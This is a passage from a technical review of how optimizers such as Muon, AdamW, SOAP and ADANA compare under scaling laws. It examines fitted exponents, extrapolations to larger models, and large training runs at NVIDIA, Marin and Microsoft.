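If the exponents are equal, the power of $C$ is zero and the speedup is the same at every scale. The mixture-of-experts runs of Hägele and colleagues seem to fit this case, since their modified Muon kept its lead over AdamW across the range of compute they tested. If the exponents differ, the speedup grows or shrinks as compute increases.

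Very small differences between the exponents matter when extrapolating. If the speedup is 1.4× and the exponents are 0.051 for the new optimizer and 0.050 for AdamW, the speedup after 1,000 times more compute is $1.4 \times 1000^{0.02}$, or about 1.6×. With the exponents swapped, it is about 1.2×. Going from 1 billion to 1 trillion parameters takes about a million times more compute, and the speedups become 1.85× and 1.07×, respectively.

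Moonshot AI's published fits for Muon and AdamW have exponents of 0.052 and 0.054. Rounding alone leaves each exponent uncertain by up to 0.0005, so if the fits are extrapolated to 1,000 times more compute, a 1.9× lead for Muon would shrink to between 1.3× and 1.7×.

Measuring a slope difference of 0.001 takes very clean data. Qiu and colleagues' four models, from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, span a factor of about 54 in compute. Over that range, a slope difference of 0.001 changes the gap between two optimizers by 0.4% of the loss, or 0.011 at a loss of 2.8. Noise between identical runs is about 0.1%, so a sweep could just detect this change. But AdamW's loss at 1.2 billion parameters also rose by 0.011 when its learning rate was twice the best value. One poor setting at the top of the size range can therefore look like a difference in slope.

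### A separate law for each optimizer

In *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) trained more than 250 models to find out how a scaling law should account for the optimizer. They compared AdamW, Muon, Scion, Shampoo and SOAP on two model families, one OLMo 2-style and one LLaMA-style, each with its own training data. They trained models of about 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters on 30, 50, 100 or 200 tokens per parameter, which is 1.5× to 10× the Chinchilla budget.

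They first fitted the Chinchilla law, $L = A/N^\alpha + B/D^\beta + E$, separately to each optimizer's runs. To test how stable the constants were, they refitted the law many times, leaving out one run each time. The table gives some of the results. The last column, calculated from the other constants, is the loss each law predicts for a 500-million-parameter model with unlimited training tokens.

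| Optimizer | $A$ | $\alpha$ | Floor $E$ | $A/N^\alpha + E$ at 500M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 4966 ± 4612 | 0.49 | 2.11 | 2.38 |
| Muon | 1148 ± 133 | 0.40 | 1.90 | 2.28 |
| Scion | 449 ± 541 | 0.34 | 1.80 | 2.29 |
| Shampoo | 3580 ± 4024 | 0.46 | 2.00 | 2.36 |
| SOAP | 2175 ± 4723 | 0.44 | 2.00 | 2.32 |

The error on AdamW's $A$ is almost as large as $A$ itself because changes in $A$ and $\alpha$ can offset each other. Doubling $A$ and raising $\alpha$ by 0.035 leaves the size penalty at 500 million parameters unchanged, and changes it by less than 10% at either end of the tested range. A change in the floor $E$ can offset most of the remaining difference. The floors in the table differ by as much as 0.31, but the totals in the last column differ by only 0.10.

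It is therefore unreliable to compare the constants of two such fits or to extrapolate from them. The fits for AdamW and Muon predict a loss 0.07 lower with Muon for a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on 24 billion tokens, which converts to a speedup of more than 8×. But rounding the constants to two decimals can alone shift each predicted loss by about 0.04, so the speedup estimate means very little.

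### Shared exponents

Volkova and colleagues then proposed a law with fewer free constants:

$$L = \frac{A}{(\rho_N N)^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(\rho_D D)^{\beta}} + E$$

They fit $A$, $\alpha$, $B$, $\beta$ and $E$ to the AdamW runs and keep them fixed. For each other optimizer, they fit only two constants. The size factor $\rho_N$ is the ratio of the model's effective size to its actual size, and the data factor $\rho_D$ is the same ratio for training tokens. If Muon has $\rho_N = 0.96$ and $\rho_D = 2.08$, it performs like AdamW on a model 4% smaller with 2.08 times as many tokens.

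In another fit, they replaced tokens with running time, measured in seconds on a machine with eight H100 GPUs, so $\rho_C$ takes the place of $\rho_D$.

| Optimizer | OLMo: $\rho_N$, $\rho_D$ | LLaMA: $\rho_N$, $\rho_D$ | OLMo, by running time: $\rho_N$, $\rho_C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 0.96, 2.08 | 1.02, 1.41 | 1.22, 1.01 |
| Scion | 0.95, 1.99 | 0.95, 1.73 | 1.04, 1.26 |
| Shampoo | 0.95, 1.55 | 0.99, 1.16 | 0.97, 1.11 |
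| SOAP | 0.95, 2.57 | 0.98, 1.75 | 0.92, 1.44 |

In the token fits, the size factors are all close to 1, so the choice of optimizer mainly affects the data term. This is what one would expect if a better optimizer gets more out of each token but doesn't increase the model's capacity.

Volkova and colleagues tuned both families by the same procedure, but Muon's data factor is 2.08 on one and 1.41 on the other. Moonshot AI's 1.9× and Qiu and colleagues' 1.4× differ by a similar amount, so architecture and data may explain part of the disagreement between other studies too.

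They fitted the shared law to models below 1 billion parameters and used it to predict the losses of the 1.5-billion-parameter models. Its error was less than half that of the separate fits. This is good evidence that fewer constants help, although the test extends the model size by only about a factor of two.

The law also has a built-in answer to the question of whether the lead grows. If $\rho_N$ is exactly 1, an optimizer's loss on $D$ tokens is the same as AdamW's on $\rho_D D$ tokens. The token speedup is then $\rho_D$ at every model size and every budget, whatever the runs look like. If $\rho_N$ isn't 1, the speedup is

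$$\text{speedup} = \left[\rho_D^{-\beta} + \frac{A/N^\alpha}{B/D^\beta}\left(\rho_N^{-\alpha} - 1\right)\right]^{-1/\beta}$$

The fraction is AdamW's size penalty divided by its data penalty, and it grows as a model trains on more tokens. The speedup therefore falls with the training budget if $\rho_N$ is below 1 and rises if $\rho_N$ is above 1. The next table shows this for a 1.2-billion-parameter model, using the constants from the separate AdamW fit. Volkova and colleagues don't state which family those constants describe, so the sizes of the speedups are rough, but whether they rise or fall depends only on $\rho_N$.

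| Muon's factors | Speedup at 1× | Speedup at 8× |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo (0.96, 2.08) | 1.88× | 1.68× |
| LLaMA (1.02, 1.41) | 1.47× | 1.55× |

The OLMo result is the opposite of what Wen and colleagues report for matrix-based optimizers, whose speedups grow with the budget in models of up to 520 million parameters. It is closer to what their published losses show for Muon alone at 1.2 billion parameters, where the speedup fell from 1.18× to 1.09×. But the direction of the OLMo result depends on whether a fitted constant is 4% below 1 or 2% above it.

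The running-time fits show how weak that basis is. For a fixed model size and optimizer, running time is proportional to the number of tokens, so switching from tokens to seconds can divide Muon's speedup by a constant but can't change whether it rises or falls with the budget. Yet Muon's size factor on the OLMo models is 0.96 in the token fit, which implies a falling speedup, and 1.22 in the running-time fit, which implies a rising one. Muon's time factor of 1.01 suggests that its slower steps cancelled nearly all of its data advantage. Volkova and colleagues caution that the time factors depend heavily on hardware and implementation.

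This law can barely represent an optimizer advantage that declines steeply with model size, as in the eleven-optimizer grid. At 1×, the OLMo factors give Muon a speedup of 1.83× at 130 million parameters and 1.88× at 1.2 billion. If Muon's lead did shrink with size, the main sign would be a poor fit.

The fit is poor for the optimizers other than AdamW. Their errors are about 20 times AdamW's on the OLMo models and 2.6 to 4.7 times AdamW's on the LLaMA models. (The listed AdamW error is identical to three digits for the two families, so one of these comparisons may rest on a copying mistake.) If the errors are mean squared differences in the logarithm of the loss, which is the scale of the fits, the law is typically off by 1.8% for Muon on the OLMo models. That is larger than the 1.1% lead the law estimates for Muon at 1.2 billion parameters and 1×.

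Poor tuning could cause some of this misfit. Volkova and colleagues tuned all hyperparameters on the 50-million-parameter model, which has only two layers in the OLMo family, but retuned only the learning rate at each larger size. Qiu and colleagues found that a weight decay tuned on a small model becomes too strong for Muon as the model widens. The shared law has no constant to account for settings that become less suitable as the model grows.

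### The forecast for 7 billion parameters

Wen and colleagues made the best-known forecast against Muon. They fitted a separate Chinchilla law to each optimizer's 16 runs (four model sizes at four budgets). The law for Muon is

$$L(N, D) = 32.7\,N^{-0.1864} + 59.0\,D^{-0.2074} + 1.806$$

The law for AdamW has exponents of 0.1555 and 0.2804 and a floor of 1.732. The two laws predict that Muon would have a slightly higher loss than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and a 1× training budget. The table gives the losses that the laws predict, and Muon's measured lead where there is one.

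| Parameters | Budget | AdamW | Muon | Muon's predicted lead | Measured lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2B | 1× | 2.902 | 2.886 | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| 1.2B | 8× | 2.752 | 2.741 | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| 7B | 1× | 2.571 | 2.573 | −0.002 | – |
| 7B | 8× | 2.479 | 2.472 | 0.007 | – |

The laws predict a loss difference of 0.002, which is smaller than their average error on the runs they were fitted to (0.003 for AdamW and 0.005 for Muon). The two curves cross at about 5 billion parameters, but an error of 0.005 in the gap would move the crossing to 3 billion or 10 billion.

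Errors usually grow outside the fitted range. For the 130-million-parameter model, a curve fitted to four AdamW losses matched them to within 0.001 but missed the loss at the next doubling of the training budget by 0.012. Extrapolating from 1.2 to 7 billion parameters spans two and a half doublings in model size and as many in tokens.

The same two laws also predict that Muon would lead by 0.007 at 7 billion parameters and 8×, a speedup of 1.25× compared with 0.96× at 1×. This prediction is doubtful too, because at 1.2 billion parameters and 8× the laws predict almost three times Muon's actual lead. Still, citing the 1× forecast as evidence that Muon loses at scale would require explaining why the same laws predict a Muon lead in longer runs.

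The fitted floors are another reason for caution. $E$ should depend only on the text, but the fits put it 0.074 higher for Muon than for AdamW. For large enough models and budgets, the size and data penalties vanish, and this difference alone decides the comparison in AdamW's favor. Volkova and colleagues' separate fits instead put Muon's floor 0.21 lower, and neither difference is likely to be real.

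Extrapolating the speedups directly, without the Chinchilla formula, also forecasts almost no advantage at 7 billion parameters. Muon's speedup at 1× was 1.41× at 130 million parameters and 1.18× at 1.2 billion, and a straight line through these two points on log-log axes gives 1.02× at 7 billion. Replacing the 1.2-billion-parameter point with the 1.31× speedup at 520 million gives 1.14× instead. The forecast therefore depends most on the 1.2-billion-parameter runs, which were the least tuned, and it supports a shrinking lead only as strongly as they do.

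### Can an optimizer change the exponent?

In theory it can, at least on simple problems. Volkova and colleagues analyze a quadratic loss, which is a sum over independent directions, each with its own curvature $\lambda_i$. The curvatures fall off as a power law, so a few directions are steep and very many are nearly flat. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining loss in direction $i$ by $(1-\lambda_i)^2$ (with the learning rate absorbed into $\lambda_i$). After $k$ steps, the loss is nearly gone in directions with curvature well above $1/k$ and has barely changed in the much flatter ones. The total loss then falls as $k^{-\omega}$, where $\omega$ depends on how fast the curvatures and the remaining errors fall off.

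Nesterov's accelerated method, a form of momentum whose memory lengthens during training, raises the exponent to $\omega + 1$. If $\omega$ is 1 and both methods have the same constant, gradient descent needs 10,000 steps to match 100 accelerated steps, a 100× speedup, and a million steps to match 1,000, a 1,000× speedup. The speedup grows with the length of the run because the exponents differ.

This appears to conflict with a law in which all optimizers share their exponents. Volkova and colleagues reconcile the two by assuming that the measured loss is a power function of the theoretical loss, with an exponent that depends on the optimizer. This assumption removes the conflict but gives no independent reason to expect equal exponents in language models.

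The calculation also leaves out gradient noise. A long memory accumulates noise along with signal, and Nesterov's method diverges when the gradients are noisy. In *Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD*, Ferbach, Everett and colleagues (2025) found a version that works with noisy gradients. They studied power-law random features, a simplified regression model whose loss falls as power laws in the number of parameters and the number of steps. Ordinary momentum, with a fixed memory, has the same exponents as plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), because over a long run it is equivalent to changing SGD's learning rate. Lengthening the memory during training and weakening the momentum's contribution at the right rate improves the exponents over a wide range of problems.

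In their simulations, Adam appeared to have the same exponent as SGD. They also got better exponents than SGD's when they trained LSTMs, an older type of language model. Since AdamW and Muon both use fixed momentum constants, this theory gives no reason to expect their slopes to differ.

### A lead that grows with size

The same five researchers applied the idea to modern language models in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*. Their optimizer, ADANA, is a variant of AdamW with

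$$\beta_1(t) = \beta_2(t) = 1 - \frac{\delta}{\delta + t}, \qquad \delta = 8$$

This makes the averages cover roughly the last eighth of the run so far, about 125 steps at step 1,000 and 12,500 at step 100,000. AdamW's momentum with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ covers about 10 steps throughout. ADANA multiplies its momentum by $(1+t)^{1-\kappa}$ and adds the current gradient. A larger damping constant $\kappa$ weakens the momentum. Weight decay decreases as $1/t$.

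The ADANA scaling sweep covered models with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters, each trained on 20 tokens per parameter. With $\kappa = 0.85$, ADANA's compute multiplier over AdamW grew with model size and reached about 1.4×. Muon and AdEMAMix also beat AdamW, but their advantage shrank as models grew.

ADANA's lead grew with model size when $\kappa$ was 0.85 or higher and shrank when it was 0.8 or lower. Someone who had tested only $\kappa = 0.75$, which was competitive on small models, would have concluded that longer memory stops helping as models grow.

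Several details weaken the comparison with Muon:

- Batches held about 65,000 tokens, an eighth of the roughly half a million that Wen and colleagues used, and small batches favor ADANA's long averages.
- The researchers didn't investigate Muon deeply, and they suspect that longer memory would help it as well.
- Fading weight decay alone improved AdamW by about 10%. Against AdamW with the same weight decay schedule, ADANA's gain at the largest sizes was somewhat over 30%.

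In a preliminary test with batches of about 524,000 tokens, ADANA's lead over AdamW still grew with model size and eventually exceeded Muon's. But the smallest model trained for only 1,743 steps and ADANA did badly on it, so some of the growth came from that poor result. The best damping also changed, with $\kappa = 0.75$ now ahead of 0.85. The study therefore supports the claim that a lead over AdamW can grow with model size more strongly than the claim that ADANA's lead would keep growing beyond 2.6 billion parameters.

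### Does Muon have a steeper slope?

Muon treats the weak directions of a matrix differently than AdamW does, which could affect the exponent even with fixed momentum. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) tests this with random-feature regression, in which the network's inner weights stay random and the optimizer trains only the last layer. The paper fits the loss as $N^{-\alpha}$ for five simplified optimizers and models with 200 to 5,000 trainable parameters.

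For data whose variance falls off about as fast as they estimate for natural language, gradient descent had an exponent of 0.12 and the stand-in for AdamW had 0.16. The stand-in for Muon had 0.31, the same as the natural gradient, which fully corrects for differences between directions. The advantage was small when the variance was spread almost evenly across directions. They therefore predict that Muon's lead over AdamW would shrink or vanish on text processed to spread its variance this evenly. Nobody has tested this yet.

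These exponents can't carry over directly to language models. With exponents of 0.31 for Muon and 0.16 for AdamW, the ratio of parameters AdamW needs to parameters Muon needs for the same error would nearly double with each doubling of model size, and no sweep shows growth that fast. The step limit probably explains much of the difference between the exponents. All five optimizers minimize the same least-squares error, which has one minimum value, but the iterative ones got only 2,000 steps at every model size. The exponents therefore partly measure how far each optimizer gets in a fixed number of steps. Ramani and Jain leave open whether the effect survives in large language models, and they cite the shrinking lead in the eleven-optimizer grid as something their model doesn't explain.

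*Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) tests actual language models with about 100 million parameters, trained on up to 10 billion tokens. As the data increased, Muon's loss fell faster than SGD's, with learning rates chosen by a search over seven values for each budget. The comparison doesn't include AdamW, so it can't show whether Muon's slope is steeper than AdamW's.

Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling*. They trained a single layer that imitates the output layer of a language model, using seven optimizers including SGD, Adam and Muon. Its loss has two parts. $L_r$ comes from weights that are still too small to make confident predictions, and $L_t$ comes from weights that point in slightly the wrong direction. For Adam, $L_r$ falls with the number of steps $t$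 as $t^{-0.48}$ and $L_t$ as $t^{-0.08}$. For SGD, both exponents are close to $-1/3$.

For all seven optimizers, twice the exponent of $L_r$ plus the exponent of $L_t$ is close to 1, so the product $L_r^2 L_t$ falls as $1/t$. A higher learning rate lowers $L_r$ and raises $L_t$ but leaves this product about the same. At the best learning rate for each budget, $L_r$ and $L_t$ stay in a fixed proportion, so the product is proportional to the cube of the total loss, and the loss falls as $D^{-1/3}$ for every optimizer. Under this account, a better optimizer lowers the loss by a constant factor but doesn't change the exponent.

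The model is far simpler than a language model, with 128 possible outputs and one layer of fixed size, so it can't show how results scale with parameter count. Its most useful result for the sweeps is that Adam's best learning rate fell as about $D^{-0.25}$, or 40% when the budget grows eightfold, while SGD's stayed the same. With one learning rate for all budgets, Adam's loss would fall more slowly with budget than it does when tuned, and the fitted exponents would differ between optimizers that have the same slope when tuned.

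## Comparisons and training runs above 1.5 billion parameters

The forecast that AdamW catches up with Muon by about 7 billion parameters is an extrapolation from models no larger than 1.2 billion. A few researchers have trained larger models with both optimizers, which tests the forecast more directly. Most of them ran each optimizer only once, so the value of each comparison depends mainly on how carefully they set up AdamW. The table starts with the comparison that has the best-tuned AdamW baseline.

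| Parameters | Tokens | AdamW's settings | Runs | Muon's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7B | 105B | Learning rate swept | Five or more per optimizer | Loss 0.006 lower in equal time |
| 30B (3B active) | 3T | NVIDIA's standard recipe | One AdamW, three Muon | Lower loss at the same batch size |
| 72B (8B active) | 1T | NVIDIA's standard recipe | One each | Lower loss with batches twice as large |
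| 8B | 159B | Chosen by hand | One each | Loss 0.04 lower, using Hyperball |

### Equal time at 4.7 billion parameters

lucaslingle began with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, trained on about 26 billion tokens, and swept the learning rate in factors of two for each optimizer. The best AdamW run reached a loss of 2.516 and the best Muon run 2.514. lucaslingle calls this a nontrivial margin, but it is less than the 0.1% that Qiu and colleagues expect between identical runs, so it is really a tie. At the same size and budget, the eleven-optimizer grid gave Muon a lead of 0.019. Muon may have had poorer settings here, since weight decay stayed at 0.1 for both optimizers and Muon's matrices apparently shared a learning rate with the embeddings, which AdamW trained.

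In the follow-up with 4.7 billion parameters, lucaslingle gave both optimizers the same training time. AdamW ran for 50,000 steps of 2.1 million tokens and Muon for 43,000, so each Muon step took about 16% longer. AdamW finished at 2.243 and Muon at 2.237.

Muon therefore reached a lower loss with 14% fewer tokens. With the loss-compute exponent of 0.05 from earlier, a loss gap of 0.006 corresponds to about 5% in compute. Together with the token savings, this gives a compute multiplier of about 1.2×, but Muon's steps were slower, so it saved only about 5% of the training time. A faster implementation like those in the section on running cost would recover most of the time lost to slower steps.

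The fitted laws behind the 7-billion-parameter forecast predict that the two optimizers will perform about equally at 5 billion parameters and a 1× budget. Muon's 1.2× multiplier at 4.7 billion parameters is evidence against that forecast, though it comes from one pair of best runs. It isn't evidence that Muon's lead grows with model size, because the batch size grew eightfold between the two experiments while the model grew fourfold, and larger batches probably favor Muon.

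### Mixture-of-experts models at NVIDIA

Khona and colleagues compared the optimizers on much longer runs. Their 30-billion-parameter model uses 3 billion parameters for each token and trained on 3 trillion tokens, or 1,000 per active parameter. Each run took about 5 × 10²² operations, roughly 35 times as many as the 1.2-billion-parameter model took at 8×.

With batches of 25 million tokens, Muon had a lower training loss than AdamW and fewer loss spikes. The loss gap was not converted into a speedup, but benchmark scores were published for batches of up to 75 million tokens.

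| Benchmark | AdamW, 25M | Muon, 25M | Muon, 50M | Muon, 75M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 73.4 | 73.7 | 74.8 | 74.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 54.5 | 58.2 | 56.8 | 55.6 |
| Coding average | 62.2 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 61.9 |
| Math average | 79.7 | 82.5 | 81.6 | 81.5 |
| Commonsense average | 81.9 | 82.4 | 82.3 | 82.6 |

Muon is level or ahead in every row at equal batch size, although three of the five gaps are half a point or less. Khona and colleagues write that Muon continues to improve as the batch grows. Its scores here don't improve steadily, but tripling the batch lowered them only slightly.

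On the 72-billion-parameter model, which has 8 billion active parameters, Muon's batches grew in stages from about 2 million tokens to 50 million, while AdamW's stayed at 25 million. Muon had the lower loss and led by 4.5 points on coding, but AdamW led by 3.3 points on math, the reverse of the smaller model's result. This reversal suggests that the individual scores are noisy.

AdamW's learning rate is the weak point of this comparison. For the 30-billion-parameter model it was 0.001, close to what the 1/width rule predicts from the best rate in the eleven-optimizer grid. But the larger model was trained with batches 50 times the size of the grid's, which held half a million tokens. The square-root rule that Khona and colleagues use for changes of batch size would raise the rate about sevenfold. Neither rule is reliable across such different models, so nobody knows how close AdamW was to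 its best performance. Khona and colleagues say they left tuning AdamW's momentum constants and ε for large batches to later work.

### The 8-billion-parameter Marin run

The largest gap in loss comes from Marin, a project that trains language models in public. Wen, Dang and colleagues report that an 8-billion-parameter model's final loss was 0.04 lower when trained using Muon and Hyperball together than when trained using AdamW. Hyperball holds the weight norms fixed. Both runs used 159 billion tokens, about 20 per parameter.

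Converting the 0.04 lead in loss into a speedup requires an AdamW loss curve at 8 billion parameters, which nobody has measured. The law fitted to the AdamW runs in the eleven-optimizer grid predicts a loss of about 2.55 at this size and budget. Unlimited tokens would remove only 0.20 of that loss, so under this law a lead of 0.04 corresponds to a token speedup of 2.2×. The power law with an exponent of 0.05 and no floor gives a compute multiplier of 1.4×. Neither curve comes from Marin's data.

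Both runs used hand-picked hyperparameters, which could account for much of the gap. At 300 million parameters, Wen and colleagues lowered AdamW's loss by 0.035 just by doubling the warmup and halving the batch size. As in the 1.2-billion-parameter comparison, AdamW ran without Hyperball, so the gap combines the effects of Muon and fixed norms.

### What adoption can tell us

Several of the largest open models were trained with Muon, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro. According to Xin, Microsoft trained its 2.8-trillion-parameter MAI-Base-2 using Muon for the matrices inside the layers and AdamW for the rest.

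Marin has done the largest training run with Hyperball. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes the model, which has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and finished training on 18 trillion tokens in November 2026. The run took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 1,800 times as many as the largest run in the eleven-optimizer grid. Marin used Muon with Hyperball for most of the matrices, Adam with Hyperball for the output layer, and plain Adam for the embeddings and several smaller parts.

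The Marin team set the learning rate with a fitted formula:

$$\eta_{\text{Adam}} = 0.0876\; T^{-0.346}\, d^{-0.345}\, \sqrt{B}, \qquad \eta_{\text{Muon}} = \tfrac{13}{3}\,\eta_{\text{Adam}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of training tokens, $d$ is the width and $B$ is the number of tokens per batch. For this run, with a width of 6,144 and batches of 46 million tokens, the formula gives a Muon learning rate of about 0.0033. Under Hyperball, each step at the peak learning rate therefore turns a matrix by about 0.0033 radians.

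Doubling either the width or the number of tokens lowers the learning rate by about 21%. Hyperball's inventors found that the best rate changed by only about 1.4× over a 16-fold range of widths, but this formula implies a 2.6× change. Their sweep used networks with four layers, which may explain the difference. The Marin team didn't assume that Hyperball makes the best learning rate independent of width.

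A full-scale run with one optimizer can't show what another would have achieved. Developers choose an optimizer from smaller tests, and they have reasons besides the number of tokens it saves:

- *Stability.* Khona and colleagues saw fewer loss spikes with Muon. A spike that forces a restart matters far more in a run that takes weeks on thousands of GPUs.
- *Batch size.* An optimizer that tolerates larger batches lets a developer spread each step over more GPUs and finish sooner, even if the number of tokens stays the same.
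- *Memory.* AdamW stores two running averages for each weight and Muon stores one. At four bytes per number, that saves about 2 terabytes on Marin's model and 11 on MAI-Base-2.
- *Tuning.* Under the width rules, Muon's learning rate for its matrices hardly changes with size, so there is less to get wrong in a run that nobody can repeat.

A developer could reasonably pick Muon for these reasons even if it saved no tokens. KL-SOAP, a version of SOAP with a more stable estimate of how rows and columns vary, would be a stronger competitor if adoption depended only on loss. Khona and colleagues found that it had a slight but consistent edge over Muon on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, and they recommend it wherever memory isn't a constraint. But it needs much more memory than Muon, and their software can't yet split its matrices across GPUs as it can Muon's.

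### Microsoft's scaling ladder

Developers cannot tune a trillion-parameter model directly, so they need a way to decide which small-scale gains to trust. In its report on MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model with 1 trillion parameters (35 billion active), Microsoft AI (2026) describes a framework built around a *scaling ladder*, a series of models of increasing size that share the same recipe. Developers train the whole series with and without a proposed change and check whether the gain persists as the models grow.

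For MAI-Base-2, the procedure combined four elements:

1. Every model on the ladder trains on the same number of tokens per active parameter.
2. Every model sees each source of data the same number of times.
3. At each size, the developers sweep the learning rate together with its product with weight decay.
4. They compare the resulting curves of loss against compute.

Without the second rule, a small model would repeat its code and other scarce text less often than the large run does, and would do best with less weight decay. Xin's small copy of the ladder avoids this by showing every model the web text once and the code and mathematics four times. The smallest model trained on 227 million tokens, a quarter of them code, so it used only about 14 million distinct tokens of code, compared with about 113 million for the largest. In *MAI-Thinking-1*, finisky describes the same kind of downsampling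 for the earlier Microsoft model.

The angular step depends mainly on the product $\eta\lambda$, so good settings lie along a narrow diagonal in a plot of learning rate against weight decay, and most runs in an ordinary grid miss it. Replacing weight decay with the product on its axis makes the diagonal parallel to an axis. The developers then fit a quadratic surface to the losses and find its lowest point. Xin did this on logarithmic axes and extended the grid whenever the lowest point fell at its edge.

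For the last step, jianyuh's (2026) notes on the earlier model give the formula $L = A\,C^{-\alpha} + E$, where $C$ is compute. Microsoft expresses each improvement as an *efficiency gain*, which plays the same role as the compute multiplier.

A scaling ladder with fixed tokens per parameter tests the effect of model size but not of training budget. According to zrss's Chinese-language notes, *MAI-Thinking-1 技术报告阅读*, Microsoft ran most of its architecture tests at 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter and its main runs at 500 to 1,000. The model behind MAI-Thinking-1 trained on 30 trillion tokens, or about 860 per active parameter. A change that passes on the ladder still has to hold at about five times as many tokens per parameter. This matters for optimizers because SOAP and Kron gained on Muon as budgets grew in the eleven-optimizer grid.

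Settings from a ladder may also depend on the learning rate schedule. With a cosine schedule, Xin found that Muon's best product of learning rate and weight decay was 1.4 times as large under the newer weight decay rule as under the older one. With a schedule that holds the learning rate constant for most of the run, as in NVIDIA's large runs, it was only 0.29 times as large. Xin has no explanation for the difference. A developer who tunes under one schedule and trains under another could therefore set weight decay far from its best value.

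### Small experiments as evidence about large models

*Algorithmic progress* is the fall over time in the compute needed to train a model to a given level. One way to estimate it is to measure the gain from each new method in a small experiment and multiply the gains together. This assumes that each gain is the same at every scale, but in the eleven-optimizer grid Muon's speedup fell from 1.41× in the smallest setting to 1.09× in the largest. Ten independent improvements that each cut compute by 1.4× would together cut it by 29×, but if each gave only 1.1× at full scale, the total would be 2.6×. Small experiments can also underestimate gains, as with ADANA, whose lead over AdamW grew with model size.

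Some training failures appear only in larger models. The standard implementation of SOAP updates its rotations about every ten steps and leaves out the newest gradient. Khona and colleagues trained a 621-million-parameter model this way. Its gradients oscillated and its loss spiked, but the oscillations died down and training recovered. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with the same implementation diverged. Updating the rotations at every step, with the newest gradient included, removed the problem.

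Gains can also disappear in longer runs. Khona and colleagues had Muon treat the query, key and value matrices of each attention layer separately instead of as one combined matrix. The separate version had a lower loss early in training, but after a trillion tokens the losses were identical.

Claims about large models often rest on extrapolation too. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports matching the base version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro with about 50 times fewer operations, for around $0.5 million of compute. It also reports that a run with ten times as much compute beat every open base model on its perplexity tests, and estimates from fitted scaling laws that a model this good would otherwise cost more than $100 million. The match with V4 Pro is a measurement, though perplexity depends on which text the testers choose. The $100 million estimate depends on extending a curve,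 and with an exponent of 0.05, a 1% error in loss changes the estimated compute by about 22%. The gain also comes from the whole training recipe, so it doesn't show how much the optimizer contributed.

These problems matter for AI systems that search for better training methods by running their own experiments. Such a system has the compute for many small runs or a few large ones. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of model size, so one run at 1.2 billion parameters takes as much compute as about 85 runs at 130 million. Xin did all 81 runs of the weight decay study on a single T4, an inexpensive older GPU. The largest runs took about 23 hours each. At the speed Xin measured, one run at the next larger size, 51 million active parameters, would have taken about 16 days, and Xin dropped it.

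Running many small experiments also makes lucky results more likely. If a system tests 100 changes that do nothing, and the final loss varies by 0.1% from run to run, the best of the 100 will look about 0.25% better than average, which converts to a 1.05× speedup. Repeating the best candidates with new random seeds would expose most of these false gains.

Rerunning with new seeds wouldn't show that a gain exists only in small models. To detect that, the system has to test several model sizes and retune the baseline at each one, because poor tuning can reverse a trend with size, as it did in Xin's comparison.
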